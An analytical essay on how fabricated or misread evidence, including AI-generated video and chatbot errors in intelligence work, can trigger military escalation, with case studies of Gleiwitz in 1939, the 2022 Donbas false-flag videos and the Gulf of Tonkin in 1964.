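# AI-generated or AI-misread evidence as a trigger for military escalation

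## How evidence leads to war, and where AI enters

In 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN reporting summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

Governments have long gone to war, or come close to it, on false evidence. Some staged the evidence themselves, while others misread an intercepted message or saw a warning computer report missiles that nobody had launched. AI has made convincing fake videos very cheap to produce. Intelligence officers also use language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) to sift material and draft reports, and faster planning software leaves less time to check the results. How much these changes matter in a given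 case depends on whether leaders believed the evidence, so the cases need to be sorted on that basis before assessing AI's role.

### Pretexts, planted forgeries and honest mistakes

A *casus belli* is an event or claim that a state gives as its reason for using force. States give such reasons partly because of international law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the state to report its measures to the Security Council immediately. The Charter sets no standard for proving that the attack happened or who carried it out. It is still disputed whether an honest mistake excuses a state. *The Downing of Flight PS752*, an RMLNLU Law Review paper on the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in 2020, proposes strict liability, which would hold the state responsible even for an honest mistake.

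Where the claim is false, it matters who produced the falsehood and whether the leaders who acted on it knew.

Sometimes a state that wants a war fabricates the evidence for it. A *pretext* is a reason that a government gives in public for a war it has already decided on for other reasons, as when Germany staged attacks along its Polish border in 1939. Better fact-checking inside such a government would change nothing, because its leaders know the truth or do not care about it. They use the evidence to persuade the public at home, a parliament that has to vote, or allies who might send troops. Those audiences need a way to test it, preferably before the fighting starts. AI makes fabrication easier, since a generated video needs no actors or captured uniforms. But a pretext does not have to be very good, and governments have managed with crude props, so easier forgery may change less here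 than one would expect.

A third state, an armed group or even a lone hoaxer could also plant false evidence so that one government attacks another. False evidence that decision-makers believe and that moves them towards force is a *mistaken trigger*. The deceived government has good reason to check the evidence and the accused government has good reason to help, so a phone call between them has some chance of preventing an attack. AI probably makes the largest difference to outsiders, because staging a border raid takes an organisation with agents on the spot, while one person with a laptop can fake a recording of a general ordering an attack.

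An honest misreading is also a mistaken trigger. An operator mistakes a fault for a missile, or a translator picks the wrong sense of a word, and leaders act on the result in good faith. A search for signs of tampering will find nothing, because the file is genuine. It helps to have a second source that could not have made the same error, and time to consult it. Planted forgeries and honest misreadings can both lead to *inadvertent escalation*, a conflict that grows although neither side intended it to.

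Some real cases involve both mistake and pretext. Officials may honestly misread evidence, then keep citing it after their own analysts have begun to doubt it. A rough way to tell a mistaken trigger from a pretext is to ask what the leaders would have done if they had learned the truth an hour before the attack. They would have called it off if they were acting on a mistake, but looked for another reason to attack if the evidence was a pretext.

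### From collection to military action

The U.S. Intelligence Community's official guide, *How the IC Works*, divides intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. That cycle centres on getting a report to decision-makers. A study of wars must also cover what happens after the report, and five steps are enough: collection, analysis, the written report, the decision and the military action. An error that enters early can pass through every later step and seem more credible as it does.

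Collection brings in raw intelligence, material that no one has yet examined thoroughly. It includes *signals intelligence* (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions), satellite pictures, agents' reports and public online posts. Public posts are the easiest way in for a forger, who can post a file where a spy service is already looking without having to penetrate the service. The file may be *synthetic media*, which are images, video, audio or text that someone has made or altered with AI. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. One defence is *provenance*, a checkable record of where a file or claim came from and what anyone has done to it since. Fakes also make genuine files less credible, which creates a *liar's dividend*, the advantage a guilty party gains when it can dismiss real evidence as fake.

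Analysts then work out what the material means. A language model can help them handle the volume, but it sometimes produces a *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains why errors in machine-learning systems are hard to catch. Nobody can work out a model's reasoning from the vast set of numbers that drives it, and a user can recognise a bad output only by testing it against a known truth. Analysts studying a foreign country's secret weapons programme have no known truth to test against, because the facts are what they have been asked to find out.

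Human habits make this worse. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of his articles for CIA analysts, Heuer observed that people tend to either accept or reject information of uncertain accuracy completely. When they accept it, they treat something 70% or 80% certain as if it were certain. People are likely to treat a chatbot's fluent answer the same way if it comes with no figure for its reliability.

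People who never saw the material learn the judgement from a written report, where the analyst's doubt is easily lost, even without AI. Heuer describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire was holding but "could be broken within a week". The analyst meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped prepare the article put it at about 80%, and the two had believed they agreed. A language model can write smoothly in any house style, so a guess and a well-founded judgement may look the same. It can also lead to *circular reporting*, in which one source reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like independent confirmation. If three offices paste the same chatbot answer into their summaries, a reader further up sees what look like three independent reports.

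At the decision step, leaders are short of *decision time*, the time between a warning and the last moment at which they can respond. A country that plans to launch its nuclear missiles on warning, after sensors show an incoming attack but before anything has exploded, has very little of it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is especially dangerous when there is barely time to check. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep the decision under human control, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that this could mean very little. If software handled everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, and a president only answered yes or no, there would still be a human in the loop, but one with no information except what the software produced.

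The same article discusses an American false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live warning computer. It argues that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the alarm for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to check information from outside that data to recognize the error, however skillfully it was analyzed.

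The last chance to notice a mistake in the evidence comes just before a strike, and faster targeting shortens the time for checking. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Military Times, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. A missile in that campaign struck a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes the school strike to an analyst's note that others missed and to computer systems that did not communicate. The sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people outright. The evidence therefore does not support blaming the strike on AI alone, but hitting a thousand targets in a day leaves little time to recheck the file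 on any one of them. A comparable error in peacetime could start a war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites AI policy specialist Chris Meserole's view that de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult if a military AI system caused an accident and another state took it for aggression. States normally clear up misunderstandings by reviewing the evidence together until they agree on what happened. If nobody can trace how the AI system works, they have less evidence to review.

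AI may also remove errors. Software could resolve conflicting signals faster than a watch officer can, restoring some decision time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars might draw in great powers, weighs such benefits against AI-generated disinformation and shorter timelines. It concludes that AI is "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of great-power war through smaller wars, but may help crisis management as much as harm it.

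### How much one alarm proves

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence ought to change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack, as judged before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The posterior odds are the odds a careful person should give to an attack after seeing the evidence.

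The numbers in this example are hypothetical. If the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the odds are 1 to 9,999. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. One alarm raises the odds of an attack to 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%.

In 10,000 occasions of this sort, there will be about one real attack and about 100 false alarms. Even with such a good sensor, any single alarm is therefore very probably false.

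Suppose a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm. Independent means that whatever fooled the first sensor does not affect the second. Multiplying by 99 again gives odds of 99 to 101, a probability of about 50%. A third independent alarm would raise it to about 99%.

If the second alarm is instead a report copied from the first, it will appear whether or not an attack is under way. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of an attack stays at about 1%. Circular reporting is dangerous because a reader who mistakes the copy for a second sensor will put that probability at 50%. Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If the second sensor has an even chance of sharing the first one's false alarm, its ratio drops from 99 to about 2, and the two alarms together raise the probability to only about 2%. Two AI models that learned from much the same data, or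 that read the same faulty file, may well be closer to this case than to independence.

Easy forgery lowers the same ratio. Suppose footage of an explosion appears after 90% of real attacks and on 1% of quiet days, for a ratio of 90. If hoaxers with video generators raise the second figure to 45%, the ratio falls to 2, so even genuine footage is weak evidence of an attack.

People are poor at combining new evidence with prior odds. Heuer gives the example of a pilot who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian, in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% Cambodian. The pilot's identifications are right 80% of the time, and most people put the probability that the jet was Cambodian at 80%. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the correct answer is 41%. In Heuer's second version, the two fleets are about equal in size, but Vietnamese jets cause 85% of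 the harassment incidents. The mathematics is identical, yet most people now take the 85% into account because it is about who tends to attack.

That finding is relevant to crises. In quiet times the low prior is just a statistic, and people neglect it. In a crisis the prior rises for easily understood reasons, such as the other side having mobilised, made threats or already fired on someone. An attack is more likely then, and leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously. The table applies different priors to the same illustrative sensor.

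| Prior chance of attack | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9% | about 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | about 92% | over 99.9% |

The sensor has the same 1% false alarm rate in the top and bottom rows, but an alarm that officers would have dismissed in peacetime now looks close to proof. A forger can also wait for the crisis and release the fake when it will be most believable. And if leaders raised their prior because of a report that rests on the same source as the alarm, they have counted that source twice.

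Something like this may have happened on a small scale in the Red Sea in December 2024, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles at ships. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the American cruiser fired two missiles at two American jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., hitting one and narrowly missing the other. The expectation of an attack can explain only part of the mistake. The first clear warning outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the strike group, who noticed a friendly marking on one of the supposed missiles.

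## Staged attacks in 1939 and the video predicted in 2022

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small group working for the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. They broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish and left a body behind. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. The group's leader, Alfred Naujocks, later described the operation under oath.

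### The Gleiwitz raid

In *Statement Alfred Naujocks*, Naujocks said that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Security Police and the SD, gave him the order in person on about 10 August 1939. Heydrich wanted proof of Polish attacks to show the foreign press and to use in German propaganda. According to the Nuremberg trial transcript on the history site PHDN (1945), Naujocks was to take five or six SD men to Gleiwitz, wait for a code word, and hold the station long enough for a Polish-speaking German to read a speech calling on Poles to strike down any Germans who resisted them.

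Naujocks waited in Gleiwitz for two weeks, asked to go home, and got orders to stay. Meanwhile Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, was preparing a larger incident elsewhere on the border, in which about a company of Germans would stage a Polish attack on German troops. He planned to dress 12 or 13 condemned prisoners in Polish uniforms, have a doctor kill them by injection, add gunshot wounds and leave the bodies on the ground. Reporters would then visit the scene, and the police would write a report. Heydrich had also ordered Müller to supply one of the prisoners, whose code name was "Canned Goods", for Gleiwitz.

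Heydrich telephoned the code word at noon on 31 August for an attack at eight that evening. The Gestapo delivered Franciszek Honiok, a 43-year-old Silesian farmer who also sold agricultural equipment. Naujocks's men laid him, unconscious, at the entrance to the station, where he died. They read their message over an emergency transmitter, fired a few pistol shots and left.

Hitler had chosen war well before the staged attacks. On 22 August, according to TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident*, he promised his generals an excuse for it, "credible or not", and a day later he set the invasion for the 26th. He then postponed the invasion, which delayed the Gleiwitz raid too. The raid was a pretext, since German leaders had ordered the false evidence themselves.

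German news reports on 1 September described an alleged Polish attack on the station at Gleiwitz. In his speech to the Reichstag that day, Hitler spoke of fourteen border incidents in a single night, three of them serious, and presented the invasion as Germany returning fire. He did not mention Gleiwitz. Because he cited the incidents together, his argument did not depend on any single staged raid.

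Prosecutors at Nuremberg introduced Naujocks's affidavit as evidence on 20 December 1945, more than six years after the raid. Most of the detail comes from this one participant, who was in Allied custody and had reason to stress that he was following orders. Erwin von Lahousen of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, gave some support to the account. He testified that his division had to help supply Polish uniforms and identity cards, though he knew only secondhand what happened to them.

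Japanese officers had used much the same method in 1931. On 18 September, members of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison force in Manchuria, set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden. They blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked the local Chinese garrison that night. The government in Tokyo had not approved the plot but accepted the conquest that followed. A League of Nations commission reported a year later that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, but by then Japan held Manchuria.

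On 26 November 1939, the Soviet Union said that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at Mainila, a Soviet border village. Finland denied it and proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet government refused and invaded Finland on 30 November. Historians generally conclude that the shells came from the Soviet side.

In each case the attacker had troops ready to move and controlled the site of the incident, so nobody else could inspect it in time. A tiny incident involving one body, a short length of track or a few shells was enough for a pretext.

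### The American warning of 3 February 2022

Russia had about 140,000 soldiers around Ukraine in early February 2022, according to *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Riemer, 2022). The United States had been publishing intelligence about them since December. In January it said that Russia had also sent operatives to eastern Ukraine for a *false flag* operation, an attack staged to look like the other side's work.

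The warning became much more specific on 3 February 2022, when the State Department spokesman Ned Price said Russian intelligence was planning a propaganda film (State Department, 2022). It would blame Ukraine for an attack and show faked explosions, corpses, wrecked buildings and actors posing as mourners. Price called the film one of several options and did not predict that Russia would use it. According to Jones (2026) in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College history of the disclosures, the props were to include Ukrainian equipment and Turkish-made drones. Jones adds that Britain reached the same conclusion in its own analysis.

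Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked for the evidence. Price replied that it was declassified intelligence and he had "just delivered it", meaning the statement he had read out. Lee said that this was an allegation, and brought up the weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Price answered that the government had to protect its sources and methods and declassified information only when it was confident in it. He said that going public might deter Russia from using the film, and that if Russia went ahead anyway, the world would know the film was fabricated. He added that the absence of a film would not mean there had never been a plan.

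"But then it's unprovable," Lee said, and logically he was right. If the film appeared, it would confirm the claim, but nothing could refute it. Under Bayes' rule, the statement counted as evidence only to the extent that the United States had a record of making such claims when they were true and not when they were false. Price ended by suggesting that doubters might want to "find solace" in Russian information, which did not answer Lee's request for proof.

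### The Donbas videos

Fakes did appear that month, but none on the scale that Price had described. DFRLab's *How ten false flag narratives were promoted by pro-Kremlin media* (2022) documents ten stories from between 1 December and 14 February that cast Ukraine as the aggressor, and describes new ones appearing almost daily. From 18 February, the Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, released a series of videos on the messaging service Telegram. Telegram sometimes preserves a file's *metadata*, the information that a camera or editing program stores in it, such as the time of recording, which most platforms delete.

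That afternoon the heads of the two separatist "republics" announced an emergency evacuation of civilians to Russia, citing a sudden rise in tension. One of them, Denis Pushilin, gave the date in his video as "today, February 18". Aric Toler of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public online material, checked the files. Meduza's *Metadata reveals that DNR and LNR leaders recorded evacuation announcements* (2022) reports that he found both men had recorded their announcements two days earlier.

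Another video from the same day supposedly came from the body camera of a Polish-speaking saboteur who had tried to blow up a chlorine tank at a sewage works in Horlivka. Its metadata gave a creation date of 8 February, and Euromaidan Press' *The busted info ops driving Russia's false flag pretexts for invading Ukraine* (2022) adds that the file had been in a folder created on 4 February. The file also contained a reference to a 2010 YouTube clip of a Finnish firing range, as Business Insider's *Russian media awash with seemingly faked videos* describes, and the explosions in the two soundtracks matched. The editors had cut out the Finnish recruits' excited "ooohs", according to Taipei Times (2022). The matching audio is stronger evidence of fabrication than the creation date, which a badly set camera clock could explain.

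On 22 February, separatists said that a Ukrainian roadside bomb had killed three civilians. Footage showed burnt bodies in a car, one with straight cuts across the skull. Bellingcat consulted an explosives expert and forensic pathologists. Waters's *Belling the cat. Metadata and manipulation* reports that all of them thought the details were inconsistent with a bomb but consistent with an autopsy before the fire. If they were right, someone had taken bodies from a morgue to use as staged casualties, as Müller had used prisoners in 1939.

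Other clips had simpler flaws. In one, a man who had supposedly just lost a leg to shelling already had the base of a prosthesis on the stump. Another, said to show a Ukrainian incursion into Russia, was filmed well inside separatist territory.

Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, told Taipei Times that the work was "really dumb and lazy". He thought it mostly failed to persuade foreign audiences, but that Russian television viewers, especially older ones, tended to believe it. If those viewers were the main audience, better fakes would have been unnecessary.

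### What generated video would change

The Gleiwitz operation took three weeks and required a site, an armed team, a Polish speaker and a murdered man, and the wider operation involved the Gestapo and military intelligence. Any participant could have revealed it, and Naujocks eventually did. A generated video needs no crew or shipment of props, so a foreign intelligence service is far less likely to learn of the plan in advance.

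The forger would also avoid most of the mistakes of February 2022. A generated clip has no true recording date that could expose it, and its soundtrack need not be taken from an old video that someone could find. Investigators would have to rely more on evidence outside the video. A real explosion leaves a crater and damaged buildings that satellites may detect, and real casualties have names, families and hospital records.

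A staged attack keeps an advantage over a generated one because it can leave bodies for people to examine. Müller wanted corpses because he planned to show them to reporters. A state that expects visitors may still kill people to provide such evidence. If it can keep visitors out, as the separatists largely could in the Donbas, a video may be enough.

The Mukden plotters acted without their government's approval, but they still needed explosives and an army stationed along the railway. Today a nationalist group, an exile movement or a few officers could fabricate footage of an atrocity. A government looking for a reason to attack could then use the footage, and would have little motive to ask where it came from.

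These fabrications did not create the will to fight. Hitler had set an invasion date before the raid on the radio station, and Russia had an invasion force in place before the chlorine video came out. Investigators debunked the video within days, but Russia still invaded. A perfect forgery would hardly have made Russia more determined, though it might have weakened the response abroad.

Two survey experiments in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) provide some evidence for that effect. One ran on the day of the invasion and the other in February 2024. Randomly chosen participants saw false Russian justifications for the war, and fact-checks by American leaders. Some, but not all, of the false claims could reduce support for sanctions on Russia and military aid to Ukraine, and highly emotional claims were particularly likely to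 change people's views. Video generators are well suited to making such emotional material.

### Whether exposing a fake in advance works

Price said the United States was publicising the plan first of all to dissuade Russia from attacking, but Russia invaded on 24 February. Riemer argues that prevention was apparently never the goal, because a West ready to fight for Ukraine would have guarded its sources more carefully. That fits poorly with Price's statement, and it seems more likely that officials hoped to prevent the war but had few other means they were willing to use.

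It is unclear whether the warning stopped the film. According to Riemer, exposure apparently made Russia cancel or at least change its pretext operations, and no film like the one Price described came out before the invasion. But Russia may have dropped the film for reasons of its own. Any effect also seems to have been limited. Metadata shows that the chlorine video was created on 8 February, five days after the warning, and the separatists still released it.

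Jones credits the disclosures with delaying the invasion by sowing distrust and confusion in Moscow, and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, also believed they had delayed it. The evidence for a delay is thin. US intelligence had pointed to an attack around 16 or 17 February, but when none came, outside observers could not tell whether Russia had postponed it or the forecast had been wrong. Jones notes that the shifting dates raised fears of "crying wolf".

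The disclosures had more effect on allies, with whom the private briefings probably mattered as much as the public statements. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO in mid-November 2021 and met considerable disbelief, especially from France and Germany. Jones writes that after about a month of further briefings, the doubters were still not convinced but agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. Sanctions and weapons followed quickly once the war began. An invasion on that scale would have shocked Europe into some response anyway, so the warnings mainly gave allies time to prepare.

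Officials were slow to believe the warnings. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which reprints an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that the head of German foreign intelligence flew into Kyiv on the evening of 23 February for meetings the next day. Polish intelligence had to help get him out. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spent months playing down the warnings, partly because he feared a panic would wreck the economy.

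Withholding the raw evidence clearly reduced trust, but it was not the only reason for the disbelief, and perhaps not the main one. One European foreign minister complained of hearing "You have to take our word for it", and told Blinken that he had believed the Americans in 2003. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, insisted that nothing held back would have made the difference. The French ambassador in Kyiv partly supported Sullivan's view, saying that the French had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking.

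The warnings prepared the wider public to be suspicious. Waters judges that Russia's justification for the war was relatively unsuccessful in Europe and North America. This was partly because anyone could check some of the evidence. Commercial satellite pictures showed the troops, which made official claims that nobody outside government could test more credible, and any hobbyist with the right software could examine the Donbas files.

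The warning did little damage to US credibility, but only because Russia invaded. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* describes earlier disclosures that went badly, including "Operation Horseshoe", an alleged Yugoslav plan for ethnic cleansing in Kosovo that later proved largely unfounded. If Russia had dropped the film and sent its soldiers home, Price's claim might well have been seen as another such failure, even if it was true and the warning had worked. Advance warnings can also harm real victims, because an audience that has heard for weeks that footage of dead civilians would be fake may dismiss genuine footage.

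Governments can reduce the problem without revealing a source by making the prediction specific. In a January 2022 report cited by Business Insider, Ukrainian intelligence officials warned that chemicals stored in Horlivka could be part of a false flag operation. The chlorine video of 18 February was set in Horlivka. The officials were unlikely to have named the right town and material weeks ahead by luck, so the match was good evidence that they had relevant information.

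AI-generated video would make such predictions less useful. A state that has hired actors and collected Turkish-made drones for a staged film loses much of that work if someone publicly describes the film in advance. With AI-generated video, the forger can respond to the warning by changing the town and the weapons and have a new version the same day.

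## The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 5 August 1964 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in reply to a naval attack that had never taken place. American sailors had reported an attack that they believed was real, and intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to confirm it. Nobody had staged the attack in the way the SD staged the one at Gleiwitz.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, worked out years later what those messages had meant. His classified 2001 history, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, drew on 122 intelligence reports, while the agency's official version had used 15. Senior NSA officials tried to block the history's release because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According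 to Official History and Intercepts* (2005). They allowed its release in 2005, after the New York Times had covered the story.

### The real attack of 2 August

Two American programmes overlapped on the North Vietnamese coast that summer. The Desoto patrols sent destroyers along the coast with a van of intercept equipment on deck. OPLAN 34A, a covert Pentagon plan, sent South Vietnamese commandos to raid it by boat. Separate offices ran the two programmes, and officials in Washington assumed that North Vietnam would not connect them.

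Commandos fired on two islands on the night of 30 July, and the destroyer Maddox then sailed into the same waters. On 2 August three torpedo boats chased it. The Maddox fired first, with three warning shots, but the Johnson administration never admitted this. The torpedoes missed, one machine-gun bullet hit the ship, and carrier jets damaged the boats. Intercepts showed that North Vietnamese naval headquarters had tried to call the attack off, so Washington thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. President Lyndon Johnson sent a protest note and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, but ordered no reprisal.

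American listeners also learned from the fight what a North Vietnamese naval attack sounded like. Shore stations had tracked the Maddox for hours, patrol boats had relayed its position, and headquarters had sent orders by Morse code.

### 4 August by the clock

Times in the table are in Washington daylight time, which was eleven hours behind the gulf. Most come from Hanyok and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). The time of the first call to Johnson comes from Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964*.

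| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:15 a.m. | Marines at Phu Bai, an intercept station in South Vietnam, warn of a possible attack on the patrol that night |
| 9:12 a.m. | Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, tells Johnson that vessels are appearing and disappearing on the Maddox's radar |
| 10:40 a.m. | The destroyers open fire; Phu Bai reports that the torpedo boat in its warning needs a tow |
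| 12:35 p.m. | The firing ends |
| About 1 p.m. | Johnson and his advisers decide over lunch to retaliate |
| 1:27 p.m. | A message of doubt arrives from Captain John Herrick, who commands the patrol |
| 2:38 p.m. | San Miguel, a Navy intercept station in the Philippines, reports the supposed attack order as a refuelling |
| 3:33 p.m. | NSA issues a translation in which North Vietnam appears to report its losses in the battle |
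| 4:08 p.m. | McNamara asks Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, whether there might have been no attack |
| 5:23 p.m. | Sharp cites the translation as the best evidence so far, and McNamara lets the strikes go ahead |
| 11:30 p.m. | Aircraft take off from the carrier Ticonderoga |
| 11:36 p.m. | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

The night was stormy, and one important radar on each destroyer was out of order. Radar contacts appeared from all directions, held for a few sweeps and vanished. When one of them turned away, officers on the Maddox took the turn as a sign of a torpedo launch, and both ships began to swerve. The sonar operators then reported more than 20 torpedoes. Herrick and the other officers eventually realised that the operators were hearing the ships' own propellers, whose noise reflected off the rudders each time the ships turned to evade.

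James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who searched the area at low altitude for more than 90 minutes, saw "nothing there but black water and American firepower". But some sailors reported a searchlight and the cockpit lights of a passing boat, and two other pilots saw gun flashes on the surface, according to Proceedings (2010).

Herrick blamed freak weather and overeager sonarmen for many of the reports, and advised a "complete evaluation before any further action taken". He also proposed an air search for wreckage in the morning. About an hour after the message expressing his doubts reached Washington, he wrote that he was certain the first ambush had been genuine, but could not say how many boats had taken part.

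The strikes destroyed an oil depot and hit 33 of 35 vessels. North Vietnam shot down two of the aircraft, killing one pilot and capturing the other. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. It let the president "take all necessary measures" against armed attack, and Johnson used it as his authority for the war that followed.

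### How analysts misread the intercepts

The Marines at Phu Bai had based their warning on half a message. The part they intercepted was mostly about one boat refueling another if a tank truck failed to arrive. The second boat was then to carry out *hanh quan* with the first. The Marines translated this as "military operations", but it can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat would be a voyage. The text named no target, but the Marines inferred that it was the American patrol and sent their warning at the highest priority. Herrick had no way of knowing that the target was a guess. San Miguel translated the same fragment, titled it a "replenishment" and sent it at a much lower priority, so the more accurate version came out seven hours after the warning.

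The 10:40 a.m. report from Phu Bai should have cancelled the warning. The NSA instead suggested that the attackers had come from another base, Quang Khe. Hanyok calculates that boats from there would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58% above their top speed.

The 3:33 p.m. translation did more damage. San Miguel had picked up two messages a few minutes apart. In the first, the sender reported having "shot at" two enemy planes and "sacrificed two comrades". The second described enemy aircraft falling into the sea. It had its own file number, which marked it as a separate message, but someone at NSA combined the two. In the combined translation, "shot at" became "shot down" and the comrades became ships. The first message was probably about the real fight two days earlier, and the second probably described American flares that observers on the coast had mistaken for falling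 aircraft.

Checking the times would have exposed the mistake. The North Vietnamese had logged the first message at 11:42 a.m. Washington time, while the destroyers were still firing. Since the message took time to write and encipher, the sender must have composed it at about the moment the shooting began, too early to count any losses. Officials in Washington received the translation three hours after the battle and naturally took it for a report on how the battle had gone.

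Someone noticed the discrepancy over the ships. Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had explained "two comrades" as either two boats or two men. In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Hanyok (2006) rejects this explanation because the Vietnamese words for "comrade" (*dong chi*) and "boat" (*tau*) have quite different meanings. The experts could have checked the Vietnamese text, but apparently did not.

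Shortly before 5 p.m., McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened. Two were the searchlight and the cockpit lights. Two more, the shots at aircraft and the sacrificed ships, came from the NSA translation. The fifth was the judgement of Sharp, who told the Joint Staff at 5:23 that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far". Three of the five reasons therefore depended on one faulty document, a case of circular reporting within a single meeting.

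They also overlooked the lack of intercepted signals from an attack. The listeners had picked up many tracking reports and orders on 2 August, but on 4 August nobody intercepted an attack order, a conversation between attacking boats or a pulse from their radars. One North Vietnamese boat had even passed on advice that a salvage tug should avoid the destroyers.

Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, disputes how much the silence proves. His rebuttal, NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), accepts that there was no attack but argues that missing messages cannot establish this. That is strictly true, but the silence is still evidence against an attack. If, for illustration, listeners would pick up some traffic in nine attacks out of ten, and none on a night without an attack, then hearing nothing divides the odds of an attack by ten.

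### What NSA left out afterwards

NSA began issuing summaries within hours of the strikes. In the third, on 6 August, it declared that intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had attacked. One of its proofs was the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". The original message, sent well after the supposed battle, was an instruction about what a torpedo boat should do when it met the enemy. McNamara found the summary insufficient, and NSA asked the intercept team on the Maddox for anything that proved an attack, but the team had nothing.

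In October the NSA compiled a chronology. Hanyok counted 59 reports relevant to 4 August. The chronology used six, all of which could be read as evidence of hostility, and left out the other 53 (about 90%), including those on the salvage work. The NSA drew on this chronology to answer Senate inquiries in 1968 and 1975.

Almost 90% of the conflicting intercepts were left out of the summaries and the chronology, which came out after McNamara had released the strikes. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes these intercepts as missing from reports to the Pentagon and White House, which makes it sound as though Johnson decided without them for that reason, but the omissions came too late to explain the bombing. They do help to explain why the official story lasted so long.

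Hanyok thinks the selection was deliberate. He found no document ordering it, but infers it from a pattern: analysts answered contrary reports with speculation and quoted fragments out of context, and the Vietnamese text of the crucial message has disappeared from the archive. Overwork might excuse a bad translation on 4 August, but it would not excuse the one-sided chronology in October. He thinks NSA staff believed the Navy had been attacked and explained away evidence that did not fit, and he rejects the idea that the White House dictated the result.

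Giles replies that the chronology was an internal history, that NSA had sent the underlying reports to its customers all along, and that Johnson had heard about the comrades and the ships. Giles also suggests that NSA may have destroyed the missing text in a routine clear-out. In response, Hanyok cites a 1967 letter in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency located the original intercepts in a Maryland depot. Hanyok makes the stronger case on whether the summaries were slanted. The evidence on motive is thinner, since sincere believers and people covering up a mistake could have left much the same files.

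### Mistake or pretext?

Other writers put more weight on Johnson's wish to act. *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later* (Prados, 2004) says Johnson and his top officials "chose to believe" in the attack. An official had drafted a congressional resolution in June, and Johnson had shelved it to protect his moderate image before the November election. His opponent, Barry Goldwater, was a hawk who would have gained from any hesitation. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964) shows McNamara discussing targets beyond the boats at 9:55 a.m., 45 minutes before the destroyers opened fire. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, part of the Defense Department's history of the war, calls the reprisal "an important firebreak".

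The U.S. Naval Institute article goes further, accusing McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence. Its case is strong on the commando raids. McNamara told Johnson privately that they had "bearing on" the first attack, then told senators that the Navy had played no part in any such actions and was not aware of them. This misled Congress about who had provoked whom, but it does not show that McNamara knew the second attack had not happened.

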